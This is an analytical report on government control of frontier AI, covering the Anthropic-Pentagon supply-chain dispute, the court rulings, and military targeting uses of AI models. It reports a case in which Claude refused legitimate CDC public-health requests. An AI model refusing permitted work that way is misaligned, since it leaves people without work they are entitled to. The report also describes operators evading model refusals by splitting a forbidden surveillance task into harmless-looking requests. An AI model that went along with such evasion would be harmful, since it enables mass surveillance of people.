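*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, wrote the paper. They think China would see an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence as a threat to its survival, and would try to stop the project before it succeeded. Chinese agents might begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, China could launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power stations, and finally bomb them.

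"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a situation in which each side can wreck the other's AI project, so neither can expect to race ahead undisturbed. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A giant computing site in the desert would be easy to find and hard to defend. The paper recommends that the United States prepare to deter hostile projects by threatening to sabotage them, keep advanced chips and model weights from terrorists, and build more of its own chips and drones.

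The argument depends on what China believes the project is for. A private developer that came close to superintelligence might provoke the same attack, so leaving the work to companies does not remove the danger. But a national project with military funding and a declared aim of winning would leave Beijing with much less doubt about its purpose. A weakness of the theory is that training runs are far harder to judge from outside than missile silos, so a government could attack a project that posed no threat or fail to notice one that did.

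Other critics object to the way Aschenbrenner frames the subject. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on securitisation theory, which studies how describing an issue as a security threat leads people to treat it as one and accept emergency measures. The essay warns that he puts national security far above humanity's common interest in avoiding catastrophe. It also argues that he gives too little thought to pausing AI development and is too pessimistic about international cooperation. He does propose offering other countries a share of the benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects. But the United States would lead this arrangement and enforce it if necessary, and China would have little reason to accept that.

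Secrecy would also weaken existing checks. Competing developers can test one another's claims, hire one another's dissatisfied staff and offer customers an alternative. If a single classified project replaced them, its leaders' mistakes or abuses would be harder to discover, and whoever commanded it might use it to seize power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024), Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill tentatively concluded that centralisation would probably be a mistake because it would concentrate power in this way.

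Free-market critics doubt the need for central control. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer observes that people demand far-reaching political control, in the name of safety, security or jobs, during every major technological revolution. This is a fair warning that such demands can be habitual, but it does not establish whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

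### How far the Manhattan Project comparison holds

In 1942 most of the scientists who understood nuclear fission worked at universities, and many were refugees from Europe. The US government could recruit them for the Manhattan Project because the country was at war and the government was the only major source of funding for their research. Today's AI experts work for rich companies that pay them partly in shares. Many are foreign citizens, who would struggle to get security clearances. If the government took over an AI laboratory, it would own the computers and model weights, but the best researchers could resign.

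The Manhattan Project relied partly on contractors. The University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Aschenbrenner's version would give companies an even larger role. He notes that American firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may not possess a finished weapon.

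DuPont could charge a dollar because plutonium was a sideline with no private market. AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of the economy depends on it. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* cites a St. Louis Fed analysis in which AI-related spending accounted for about 38 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, though some economists dispute the figure. Officials who took over the laboratories would have to keep their commercial business running, close it, or separate it from the secret work. The B-29 bomber, which cost more to develop than the atomic bomb, may be a closer parallel. Boeing developed it for the military and later used what it had learned from its bombers to build civilian jets.

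The Manhattan Project's secrecy kept information from Congress much more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the bomb, and Truman learned the details after he became president. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in 1949. Secrecy also drew Soviet attention to the research. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

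An AI project would be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project was. Satellites can photograph large data centres, power companies know how much electricity they use, and people would notice if hundreds of well-known researchers disappeared. The product would also be easier to steal. The information Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union saved its scientists time, but they still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it.

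The Manhattan Project began as a race to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. By late 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was not close to having one, but the project continued. Anyone proposing a race with China today should have good evidence that China is racing too, and should say in advance what would justify stopping.

### Government-owned computing and the 2027 budget

The Trump administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its fiscal 2027 defence budget, as MeriTalk reported. By comparison, the whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or between $30 billion and $40 billion in today's money.

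The largest known part of the plan is the "AI Arsenal", for which the Pentagon wanted $29.5 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The department now pays for scattered groups of chips. It would replace them with new supercomputers at several sites, in hardened data centres built to the standard for highly classified work. An official said other federal agencies would benefit too. The budget also has a $4.2 billion procurement line for "sovereign AI infrastructure", according to MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*. It is unclear how much these sums overlap.

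The data centres would make the Pentagon less dependent on cloud companies and let it run several developers' models, or open-weight ones, on its own machines. It would still lack the researchers and commercial data needed to become a frontier developer. It would also need continued funding to pay for electricity and to replace chips, which go out of date within a few years.

The administration put the $46 billion in a separate $350 billion defence package, which it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve certain spending by a simple majority and without a filibuster. Emil Michael told Republican senators privately in August that the country needed to spend heavily on AI to stay ahead, according to *Pentagon seeks 4th budget reconciliation package on military funds* (Gökmen, 2026). House Republicans had offered a framework with only $60 billion for defence,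 and the Senate did not vote on one before the November elections, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026).

Democrats then won both chambers, which left Republicans a few weeks to act before January. Adam Smith, who is due to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants a defence budget of no more than $1 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump's $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats*. The committee's Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). On 18 November the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, still called it an "open question" (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*).

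Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's requests into the regular defence bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names munitions, drones and missile defence among the priorities but not AI infrastructure, although the list is not exhaustive. The committee complained that the government had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. As of late November, Congress had not approved the $46 billion and was unlikely to do so.

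### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the programme that officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, supercomputers and quantum computers. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The Energy Department, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, leads the programme.

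Researchers submitted more than 5,000 proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The Energy Department's October awards brought the first year's total to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Teams from national laboratories, universities and companies apply together. They usually own what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it.

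About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and industry has promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting it. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered at most $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. The mission resembles the Manhattan Project in its use of national laboratories, but it is open, largely civilian, and designed to apply AI to science, and companies still build the frontier models it uses.

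### What officials and company leaders want

Several company leaders discussed nationalisation publicly in March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but thought this unlikely on the current path, Futurism reported. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, warned that an industry that destroyed office jobs while refusing to help the military would bring nationalisation on itself. Musk replied "Good point" to Karp's warning, which also served Palantir's interests.

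By the summer, discussion had turned to government stakes in AI companies. Senior officials held early talks on the idea with the companies, including with Altman, according to a NOTUS report that Dolan cites. Trump said it could become "a partnership with the American public". Mint cited July reports that Altman had discussed offering 5 per cent of OpenAI and wanted other leading developers to contribute similar stakes to a public fund. Such stakes would let the public share in the profits, and might make a more drastic takeover less popular.

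The Pentagon has shown little interest in running the AI laboratories itself. Cameron Stanley, its digital and AI chief, said in September that the department wanted to "harness" the industry's "commercial dominance", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Trump has meanwhile tried to direct companies the government does not own. In November he threatened "tremendous penalties" for any American company that builds data centres abroad, the Los Angeles Times reported.

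## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for every lawful purpose, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers security, and it restricts use of the supplier's products in government or defence work. Officials had normally reserved it for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California and losing in Washington. In late November 2026 the Pentagon still treated the company as a risk.

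### The contract and the ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In the 59-page ruling, dated 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, set out the facts that neither side contested.

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, since March 2025. Its security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting the company a top-secret facility clearance. Anthropic wrote a looser usage policy for these customers than for its ordinary ones. Pentagon staff could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

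In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause in every contract for AI services. That left Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, little room to make an exception for Anthropic.

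Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael exchanged drafts by email from December to March. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, but by then both sides were also arguing in public. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the clause. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, as Lin later pointed out, because the Act is for suppliers the country needs and the designation is for suppliers it cannot safely use.

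Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar departments six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted an order for his department to designate the company. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, from selling any to Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it.

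The paperwork came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove the company's products. Yet on the morning of 4 March Michael had emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" about the latest contract draft, which they never signed.

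### The case for each side

The Pentagon's first argument is that soldiers should answer to an elected president and the laws Congress passes, not to Anthropic's unelected directors. Missile makers do not decide which targets their missiles may hit, and Hegseth saw no reason to give a software company that power. If each supplier set its own limits, an officer using several models would also have to remember what each one could be used for.

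The department also feared delays in combat. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer under missile attack might not have time to make that call. Thayer (2026) raises a similar concern in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a model that operations depend on.

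Amodei made a technical argument about weapons, telling the Pentagon that Anthropic's training and testing did not show Claude to be safe for lethal autonomous warfare. Such models sometimes make confident mistakes, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. A reader can check a reference that a chatbot has invented and discard it, but a missile strike on the wrong target can't be undone. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

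On surveillance, Anthropic argued that Congress had written the existing laws without AI in mind. An agency can lawfully obtain many separate records about a person, such as purchases, movements and public posts, but in the past it lacked the staff to combine them for millions of people. A model could do that cheaply, so a promise to obey the law might not prevent mass surveillance. The company also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

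The Pentagon's democratic argument is strong against a company that wants to approve individual operations, but much weaker against one that declines to sell its product for a particular purpose, especially when the buyer has other suppliers, as Hegseth said the Pentagon did. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in approving operations beyond its usage policy.

Anthropic's technical argument is sound for now, since a developer usually knows its model's faults better than a customer does. But the argument would no longer hold if the models became reliable enough, and the Pentagon has its own testers and review process for autonomous weapons. The surveillance argument points to a real gap in the law. A contract is a poor way to fill that gap, because it binds the government only when the government uses that company's model, and the company can change its mind.

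### Two statutes in two courts

Anthropic filed both of its lawsuits on 9 March. It needed two because Hegseth had used two statutes, and challenges to actions under one of them must by law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin's case in California concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if "an adversary" might sabotage one, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. The D.C. Circuit case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. It covers the same kinds of sabotage, but by "any person", and its list ends with "or otherwise manipulate".

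On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the government from enforcing Trump's and Hegseth's announcements and the § 3252 designation while she considered the case. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

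On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges still agreed to hear the case quickly, because Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime.

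At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges sounded sympathetic to the Pentagon. Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no sign of malice by Anthropic and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

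#### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin found for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To win this claim, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could have defeated the claim by proving that it would have done the same without the criticism.

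Much of the evidence came from the officials' own statements. In a post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael concluded in a memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and no official had recorded them as a security risk until the dispute became public.

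Lin also found that Michael had misunderstood the technology when he warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before anyone uses it. Government lawyers dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do this, and that the government had no specific reason to suspect Anthropic.

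In her view, stubbornness in a contract negotiation did not make the company an "adversary" under § 3252, because Congress had aimed the law at covert sabotage. Hegseth had also skipped several required steps. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not explain which milder measures he had considered. The failure to tell Anthropic of the allegations beforehand also violated its right to due process, because it had no chance to correct the mistake about how its models work.

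Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had no constitutional power to order agencies to stop using its products. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that Judge Lin later made her injunction permanent.

At the start of September, Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, because Lin had dealt only with § 3252. The designation under § 4713 had been in force since March. The D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend it and had not yet decided whether it was lawful.

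#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The federal court upheld the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude within the meaning of § 4713 when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

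By then the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could change Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority relied instead on the company's role in training the model, the updates it might supply, and past cases in which Claude had refused government requests, even though Anthropic had since resolved them. The judges also accepted Hegseth's wish for a clean break, so he did not have to review every system that used Claude and decide which could safely keep it.

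Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction the government disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says that even a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills might now count as a supply-chain risk, because it could deny the government access.

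The two courts disagree about the Constitution but not about the wording of the statutes. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, because that law requires an adversary and the statute before him does not. On the constitutional question, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused the any-lawful-use clause, and that the company's public statements played no part, since the department had tolerated years of its advocacy and kept negotiating throughout. Lin took the continued negotiations as evidence that officials never really thought Anthropic dangerous.

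The majority is surely right that the refusal caused the break, since Hegseth's deadline was about the clause. But the refusal explains only why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, not why Hegseth also tried to stop thousands of other companies from doing business with Anthropic, or why officials announced the punishment before assembling their reasons.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*)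 expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. The judges had not announced a decision by late November.

### The move off Claude

The 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed at the start of September, but the Pentagon was still removing it when the D.C. Circuit ruled later that month. In the meantime, American forces had used the model in the war with Iran. Asked on 20 November whether the department still used Claude, Michael told CNBC "not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also ruled out using it for supply-chain work and for tasks that Anthropic refuses to support.

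His answer does not rule out other uses. Lin cited news reports from April that the Pentagon's National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. Michael treats Mythos as a separate matter because it is good at finding and repairing software flaws. A department that truly feared sabotage by Anthropic would be unwise to let one of the company's models examine software for weaknesses.

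In the same interview, Michael said that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account of the negotiations. She found that the company had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions.

The purchasing rule forbids other Pentagon contractors to use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of the contract", but it is unclear what that covers. National Law Review asks whether it includes a payroll program that runs on Claude, or a common office tool with Claude inside it. Some contractors may well remove all Anthropic products to be safe, which would make the designation nearly as broad as the boycott that Lin struck down.

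Anthropic has survived the loss of this business. It told Lin that the government's actions could cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Yet investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. Its commercial sales were growing fast enough to absorb the loss, and Lin's injunction protected its other government work. A small company that sold mainly to the armed forces could not have afforded to refuse the clause.

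### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have done

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as scoring citizens. The parts of the contract that OpenAI published are less absolute. They let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and forbid the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. American policy does not require a person to approve each attack, so this limit could permit much of what Anthropic's limit forbids, and the Pentagon can also rewrite its own policy.

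After criticism, OpenAI added a term against the intentional surveillance of Americans. As practical safeguards, it also runs the models in the cloud, where they cannot steer a drone that has lost its connection, keeps its own safety filters, and assigns engineers with security clearances to the work. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He had reason to be critical, since OpenAI had just taken his customer, but he was right that such safeguards depend on the Pentagon letting OpenAI keep and use them.

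Google signed a classified agreement in April 2026, and its terms are known mainly from a report in The Information. The contract reportedly allows the government to use Google's models for any lawful purpose. It describes the models as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operations, so this wording expresses the company's preferences and leaves the decisions to the government.

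Microsoft is a rare example of a supplier enforcing its terms against an intelligence agency. In August 2025 the Guardian, with two Israeli publications, reported that Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's files, found evidence for parts of the report, and in September disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used.

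This was possible partly because the unit used Microsoft's own data centres, so the company had billing records to examine and services it could switch off. It also depended on journalists with good sources and months of protest by Microsoft's employees. But the company did not discover the surveillance by itself. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centre soon after the first article appeared, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud.

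### What a usage restriction can prevent

A company's usage restriction can restrain military operators in four ways. Operators may learn from its wording what is forbidden, the company may notice a breach, the model may refuse the task, or the company may cut off service. All four checks are weakest on a classified network.

#### Wording

A clear written limit can prevent violations. A military lawyer who reads "no mass surveillance of Americans" in a contract can advise an officer against starting it, and an analyst who objects to an order can point to the text. However, Anthropic's limits leave much uncovered, including surveillance of foreigners. A court would also have to decide how many people an agency must watch before its surveillance counts as "mass".

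The limit on autonomous weapons has a similar gap. An officer who approves each of Claude's recommended targets within seconds has still made the formal decision, so nobody has broken the contract.

A clause that permits any lawful use avoids arguments about definitions but adds no restrictions beyond existing law. Government lawyers usually decide in secret what is lawful, and few people outside government can challenge them.

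#### The supplier's view

Anthropic could not have seen a breach of its limits on how the Pentagon uses its model. Lin described the limits as purely contractual, because the company cannot enforce them technically and cannot see how the model is used. A monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

Anthropic therefore depends on others to tell it how Claude is being used. An Anthropic executive once asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later assured the department that the company had no objection, but Michael still listed the question in his memorandum as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Other suppliers will have noticed that asking about possible misuse can count against them.

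The government could give suppliers a safer way to find out whether anyone had broken the contract's terms. An inspector with the right clearance might read the logs and tell the company only yes or no. This would keep the operation secret and still give the contract some force.

#### Refusals built into the model

Anthropic can train Claude to decline certain requests, and a copy installed on a classified network will still decline them even if Anthropic isn't monitoring its use. For example, Claude might refuse to help an operator build files on every member of a peaceful protest.

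A model relies on the information its operator provides, and cannot check whether a court has approved an act of surveillance or whether a lorry in a photograph carries missiles. An operator can also divide a forbidden job into harmless-looking requests, asking first for a table of names and later for a table of addresses.

Refusals can block legitimate work too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Research on a dangerous virus can look much the same whether its purpose is to stop an outbreak or start one. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but government lawyers later cited the problem in court as a reason for distrust.

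The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes built-in refusals legally risky for suppliers. Unenforceable written terms might have troubled the judges less than training that stops the model from doing something. The restriction most likely to restrain an operator therefore also gives the Pentagon the clearest grounds to exclude the supplier. If the ruling stands, a cautious supplier will probably remove refusals from its military models and keep its principles in the contract, where they have less effect.

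#### Termination

As a last resort, a supplier can stop supplying. Microsoft could do this because it ran the computers, but Anthropic cannot switch off a copy of Claude inside a classified network. It can only withhold new versions and technical help, and the Pentagon could keep running the old model for as long as it chose.

Ending a contract also harms people who have done nothing wrong, such as medical planners or analysts looking for hostages, so a supplier will hesitate to do it over one unit's conduct. The Pentagon may also soon have a replacement, since it has agreements with eight other companies and can run open-weight models without anybody's consent. Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it failed to help during the phase-out.

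A company's refusal to sell can still slow a project or make a secret policy public. Anthropic's refusal caused a dispute that put the Pentagon's emails, memoranda and contract demands before a judge, who published much of what they contained. But as far as anyone outside the Pentagon knows, the refusal came before any forbidden use. Once officers have a model on their own network, the company that made it can do little to find out how they use it.

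## What armed forces and intelligence agencies do with frontier models

Soldiers and analysts use frontier models mostly for office work, such as drafting reports and summarising documents. A smaller number use them to sort intelligence and plan attacks, in systems that also contain older image-recognition software. American officials have said a good deal about how many people use these systems and how fast they work, but very little about which part of the work the language model does or how often it is wrong.

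### The Maven Smart System

Maven refers to both the image-recognition programs of the original Project Maven and Palantir's Maven Smart System, which shows their results on one screen with drone video, maps and intelligence reports. American forces began using the image-recognition programs in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

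The language models came later, starting with Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that all of Palantir's work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago". He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, as reported in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael had led the break with Anthropic, so he had reason to praise the replacements.

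A senior official told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy secretary of defence ordered officials to make it a "program of record", which gives a system a regular place in the budget. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). On 1 October the Marine Corps extended its licence from selected units on a secret network to the whole service, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Wider use gives commanders a shared picture, but it also means that a fault in Maven affects far more of them at once.

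### One lorry in the targeting chain

The targeting chain is the series of steps from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. Suppose again that a lorry parked at the edge of a town may be carrying missiles. The Pentagon has not published a full account of which software does what, so we have partly inferred the language model's role at each step from what such models do well.

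The chain starts with sensors, such as a satellite that photographs the town, a drone that films it, and a listening station that records nearby phone calls. Conventional software cleans up the signals and lines up the pictures with a map. A language model can turn a plain request, such as "anything new at the depot since Tuesday", into database searches or a request for another drone flight. It can't supply what the sensors missed. If cloud covered the town for two days, every later step has to work without images from those days.

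Older software does most of the detection. Engineers train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures, and it draws a box round a lorry and adds a label and a confidence score, such as "missile launcher, 0.82". The score reflects how closely the lorry resembles launchers in the training pictures. It is not the probability that the lorry is a lawful target, and it can be badly wrong in a landscape missing from the training pictures. A frontier model can describe a picture in words, but a specialised network scans hours of video faster and more cheaply.

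Even a correct detection can mislead. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says he and his friends were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

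Analysts next combine the detection with other intelligence, a step they call fusion. Conventional software matches information by place and time, for example by listing every phone call made near the lorry that morning. A language model is most useful when the information is in prose. It can read a prisoner's statement, a translated call and a month of patrol reports, and pull out every mention of a lorry at that address. Terrill reports that, according to officials, Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. But a model may invent a link between two reports, count one rumour twice, or rely on an old record.

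Outdated records may have contributed to the worst known strike of the war in Iran. On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile, probably American, hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed at least 168 people. The school building had been inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and it is not known whether Maven played any part in the strike.

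Once an analyst has confirmed the target, Maven recommends ways to strike it, suggests weapons and ranks the options, according to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. Software can do this without a language model, using a formula that weighs the target's importance against factors such as the distance to the nearest armed aircraft. Israel's Lavender, which rates people instead of objects, reportedly identified 37,000 potential targets in Gaza. A language model can write several plans with arguments for and against each, and *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes language models as promising for producing such plans quickly.

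Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional commission that small changes in the input to a statistical system can greatly change its output, Military Times reported. A reworded patrol report might move the lorry from tenth place to first in a model's ranking. The reasons a model gives for its ranking may also have little to do with how it produced the ranking, so a persuasive explanation is weak evidence that the order is right.

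A commander then decides whether to attack, usually with a military lawyer's advice. Conventional software checks the coordinates against a list of protected sites, such as hospitals, and estimates how far the blast would reach. A language model can condense a long file to one page, look up the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) and draft the legal paperwork. Its summary may leave out the one sentence in which an analyst doubted that the lorry was a launcher, and a reviewer in a hurry may not open the full file.

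Language models play the smallest role in the attack itself. Other software passes the coordinates to an aircraft or missile battery, and a model might at most draft the order. A wrong digit in the coordinates sends the bomb to another street. A targeted lorry may also drive away after the strike is approved, or a bus may stop beside it. A faster process helps at this stage because it leaves less time for the situation to change.

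Image software compares pictures from before and after the strike. A language model can then combine the result with pilots' reports and intercepted calls to draft a damage assessment. Aerial images can show a collapsed roof but not who was under it. If the draft repeats the original label, it will record a destroyed launcher even if the target was a lorry carrying vegetables, and nobody will learn from the mistake. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked at the same hearing how far the Pentagon verifies the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

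Without such checks, it is very hard to say whether AI has made targeting more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that AI improved accuracy or reduced harm to civilians in the early years of Maven. His analysis covers Somalia, where civilian harm increased after Maven arrived. But Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, and the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the timing does not show that the software caused the increase.

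### GenAI.mil and the January 2026 strategy

Most military users access frontier models through GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to its 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

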